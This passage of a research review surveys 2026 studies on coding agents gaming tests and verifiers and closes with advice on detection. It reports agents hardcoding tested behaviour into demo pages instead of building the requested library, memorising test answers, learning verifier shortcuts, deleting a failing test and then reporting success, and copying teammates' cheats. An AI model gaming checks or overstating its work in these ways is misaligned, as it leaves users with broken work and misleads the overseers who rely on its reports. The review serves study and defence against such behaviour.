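| Shortcut learned in training | The model produces what the check accepts instead of what the task asks for | The result fails when irrelevant details change, and the habit grows as training against the check continues |
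| Weakened check | The agent deletes, loosens or bypasses a test | The record of changes shows the edit, and the agent's reasoning may explain it |

How an agent responds when told its work has failed can also suggest whether it overlooked a mistake or knowingly took a shortcut. When Cuadron and Gupta told agents only that verification had failed, the agents fixed between a tenth and a third of the mistakes they had missed. Naming the failing test raised this to between a quarter and a half. The agents had evidently overlooked some mistakes they could fix, although an agent that had knowingly taken a shortcut might also fix it when caught.

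The agent's own text can be more direct evidence. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and examined 681 runs that two judging models had classed as reward hacking. In 404 of them (59%), the agent named the shortcut or questioned whether the method was valid. In 291 of those, it presented the shortcut as a successful strategy. The agent may have recognized the shortcut in the other runs too, since a model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced it.

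### High scores without the requested library

In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) gave two coding agents a data table written for the web framework React and asked them to recreate it for another framework, Angular. The result had to be a library of components that other programmers could reuse. One agent ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and the other on GPT-5.5, both in GitHub's Copilot command-line tool.

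The researchers had 222 browser tests that clicked and typed in the table as a user would. A component does nothing until it is on a page, so the tests ran on a demo page, which was supposed to use the library. Each agent worked three times under each of three conditions:

- It had no access to the tests, and the researchers ran them afterwards.
- It could run the tests and see their names and results, but not their code. The instructions described them as an aid and not the goal.
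- It had the same access, but the instructions left out that caution and told it to finish once the tests passed and it had covered the task's requirements.

The researchers then inspected the table's selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation. The last column shows how many of these four functions the demo page handled without the library.

| Model | Access to tests | Tests passed in each run | Functions that bypassed the library |
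|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 177, 165, 189 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | With caution | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Without caution | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 1, 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | None | 148, 166, 173 | 0, 0, 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | With caution | 221, 222, 161 | 3, 3, 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | Without caution | 222, 221, 221 | 3, 4, 3 |

Without the tests, both agents built real libraries that lacked between 33 and 74 of the tested behaviours. They checked their work only with unit tests, which never operated the table in a browser. One agent considered a browser test but decided its unit tests were enough.

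With access to the tests, 11 of the 12 runs scored 221 or 222, and in the remaining run the agent never used them. In seven of the 12, the agent wrote some of the tested behaviour directly into the demo page, and the library's version of that behaviour was unused or missing. In one run, GPT-5.5 put everything into a single 1,758-line file with no library, then reported that it had implemented the components.

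To confirm that parts of a library were unused, the researchers disabled them and reran the tests. When they disabled the resizing code in one GPT-5.5 library, all 29 resizing tests still passed. The same change to a Claude library that the demo did use made 12 of the 29 tests fail.

Access to the tests also led the agents to do less testing of their own. Claude wrote 10 or 11 test files in each run without access and none in its six runs with access.

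Several agents raised a score meant to measure a library without delivering a working one, which fits the usual meaning of reward hacking. Ma and colleagues don't call it that, because the tests were accurate and a correct library would have passed them all. It is less clear whether the agents knew what they were doing. One GPT-5.5 run planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", which sounds deliberate, but its final report described a complete library, so the agent may not have noticed what was missing. The study covered only two models and one task, so it can't show how common the problem is.

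### Visible tests, hidden tests and the gap between them

A second set of tests that the agent never sees can put a number on the problem. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, set agents 30 programming tasks, ranging from a reader for a simple data format to an operating system kernel. The agent gets a written specification and visible tests, each of which covers one feature. Hidden tests combine those features in ways that the specification already requires. The gap is

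share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

One task is to build a database. The visible tests check separately that it can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups. A hidden test might need all three at once, for instance to list the departments whose average salary is above some limit. One agent wrote separate code for each feature, and the grouping code couldn't find the columns that a join had added. The database passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones.

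Another task is to build a compiler for the programming language C. Three compilers show how differently a gap can arise:

| Program | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database with separate features | 100% | 35% | 65 |
| Compiler that memorised the visible tests' answers | 97% | 0% | 97 |
| Real compiler from earlier in the same run | 53% | 43% | 10 |
| Compiler that Claude built with human guidance | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 |

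The agent that memorised the answers had already written a real compiler. The search software kept the candidate with the best visible score, which was the useless program with memorised answers rather than the compiler.

Nobody had optimised the human-guided compiler for SpecBench. Its developers had relied on a standard collection of more than 900 valid C programs, all of which the compiler handled correctly. But the collection contains no invalid programs, so the developers' tests missed that the compiler accepted many of them. This unintentional omission left a gap of 14.5 points.

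Gaps were larger on longer tasks. The 90th-percentile gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. But length is a poor predictor of the gap on any single task (*R*² = 0.21), because some long programs divide into independent parts.

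All the models passed nearly all the visible tests, but weaker models passed fewer hidden tests, so they had a larger gap between the two pass rates. Even the strongest models had some gap, and longer searches didn't reliably close it.

A positive gap isn't necessarily evidence of reward hacking, though Zhao and colleagues treat it that way. Combining features is harder than building them separately, and a weaker model may just be worse at it. When they inspected the failures, they found that deliberate exploits were rare and that most failures came from isolated features or missed edge cases. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) makes the related point that the gap measures a difference in test results and is not a direct measure of cheating. A small gap can also be misleading, because a program that fails every test has a gap of zero. The gap is therefore only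 informative alongside the hidden score.

Showing the agent more tests had mixed effects. When Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible set, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 for the database but rose by 25 points for the C compiler. They suggest that extra tests help an agent that can already do the work and lacks only feedback.

### Learning to satisfy a verifier

A model can also learn a shortcut in training and use it later. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes several trains and their cars and lists which trains go east. The model has to find a rule that explains why, such as that a train goes east if it has a red car. A simple verifier only checks whether the rule gives the right direction for each listed train, so it also accepts an answer that names the eastbound trains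 without explaining why they go east.

To detect such answers, the researchers renamed every train and car and tested the same answer again. They counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed before the renaming and failed afterwards, as a list of the old names would. A rule about red cars would still work.

On 1,000 puzzles, GPT-5 gave 4 shortcut answers and the much smaller GPT-5 nano gave 368. GPT-5 mini gave none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and more than 80 at high. Across all models, 458 shortcut answers occurred in the harder half of the puzzles and 40 in the easier half. Some shortcut answers contained a list inside what looked like a rule.

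Helff and colleagues found no shortcuts in models that, as far as they could tell, had not been trained with rewards from automatic verifiers, though they had to presume how OpenAI's models were trained. Such training doesn't always lead to shortcuts. The open model Olmo 3 was trained this way and gave no shortcut answers, but Olmo 3.1, which had more of the same training, gave 13.

A controlled experiment is stronger evidence. The researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model on the puzzles, changing only the verifier. One copy earned reward when its answers passed the simple verifier, and the other only when its answers passed after the renaming. With the simple verifier, the model began to earn more than its answers would have earned after renaming at about step 250. By step 500, the gap was about 3.5 points out of a possible 10. With the stricter verifier, the gap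 stayed near zero. This shows that a model can learn a shortcut from training with a weak verifier, at least when the model is small and trained on one kind of puzzle.

### Overstated success in real sessions

These studies used tasks that researchers had set up. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), from the non-profit research organisation Transluce, examined about 8,600 sessions of ordinary work, some from the public collection SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own staff. A judging model flagged sessions in which the agent overstated its success or weakened the review of its work without permission. A case counted as severe if it was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent, or had serious consequences, such as putting unreviewed code into a live product.

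| Severe behaviour | SWE-chat sessions | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Overstating success | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| Weakening review | 1.9% | 0.0% |

In one session, an agent had to update a set of tests after a change to the program. It couldn't get one test to work, so it deleted it. In its reasoning, the agent acknowledged the deletion and added that most of the core functionality was intact. It then reported to the user, with a green tick, that the tests had been converted. The agent had not overlooked the deletion, but a user who read only the report would not have known about it.

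The rates in the two collections differ widely, and the sessions had different users, tasks and models, so neither rate applies to coding agents in general. Zhang also warns against using the data to compare models, because each model worked on different sessions.

Reward hacking rates from benchmarks vary even more. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) reports results for four recent models on two existing reward hacking benchmarks. The models cheated on 78% to 100% of the tasks in one and on at most 2% in the other. A model's rate on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

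### Cheating that spreads between agents

An agent can pick up a shortcut from another agent's work without further training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade working around the test and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when working alone.

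Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% cheated. The cause was a sentence in the team's instructions saying that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. When agents working alone were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and instructions without the sentence. The sentence made passing the tests look like the goal, though it didn't permit cheating.

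Of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat accepted in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. A problem that tempts one agent may also tempt its teammates, so this comparison probably overstates the effect of the record. In a controlled version, Vaid planted one accepted cheat in some records and none in others. The planted cheat raised Luna's cheating rate from 44% to 96%, GPT-4.1's from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs in which it saw an accepted cheat.

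Rejecting cheats gave limited protection. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw them went on to cheat. A cheat in the record still shows agents how to pass the test, whatever its label. A warning from an honest agent worked much better if it came before the cheat was accepted. After the warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record left the cheat unlabeled, compared with 82% when the record showed it as accepted.

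The habit could also carry over to another problem. Some agents then worked on a second problem in the same conversation, with nothing in the record. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat earlier, 70% cheated on the second problem, against 32% of the rest. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so starting a new session removed most of the effect. All of these problems involved programming and a single faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results don't show how often this happens in ordinary teams of agents.

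### What to do about it

The most direct protection is to hide some tests from the agent. For the payments table, the company could take two months of correct totals from its accounts and keep them hidden, and checking the agent's work against them would expose the misread date. Good hidden tests combine features and include invalid inputs, since visible tests often cover neither. Whoever writes the tests shouldn't benefit when the work passes, because that could lead to collusion, as training a coder and a tester together can. Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests.

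Hidden tests lose value as the agent learns their results. In *Building to the Test*, the agents never saw the test code, but the test names and results were enough to guide their work. If an agent revises its program after every hidden result, passing those tests becomes part of its goal, and someone has to write new ones for the final decision.

More tests on the same demo page, even ones hidden from the agent, would not have revealed the unused libraries. Someone had to use the product as its users would, by installing the library in a new application. Another quick test is to disable a part that should matter. If everything still passes, either the tests don't cover that part or the product doesn't use it.

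Reviewers should also compare changes to tests with changes to code. One way is to run the original, unedited tests on the new program. Some failures will be legitimate, because a program that is meant to behave differently needs different tests, but each failure needs an explanation. *FrogNano* (2026), a paper on a small coding agent, uses a grader that discards the agent's edits to any test file used for grading. It still records such an edit as attempted reward hacking, even though the edit can't affect the score. The same edit might succeed under a weaker grader.

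Deleted tests may be few enough to inspect individually. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) found that, in 391 Java projects, agent-supported changes added tests more often than human changes of the same size, but modified or deleted them less often. The study covered only accepted changes, so reviewers may already have removed some of the worst cases.

Telling agents not to cheat helps but isn't enough. Roth and colleagues left solutions and tests where agents could find them, next to a note telling them not to look. A general instruction to avoid unintended solutions reduced cheating in four of the five agents but didn't eliminate it, and the fifth cheated more often. Agents also cheated more on harder tasks, so their work on those tasks deserves closer review.

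Finally, people need to examine a random sample of accepted work, because rejected work doesn't include anything the check wrongly passed. The sample has to be fairly large. If 1.8% of sessions contain a severe overstatement, as in SWE-chat, a random sample of 50 sessions has about a 60% chance of including at least one, and a 95% chance requires 165 sessions. The reviewer also has to recognise the problem, which in the case of the deleted test meant reading the changes as well as the agent's report.
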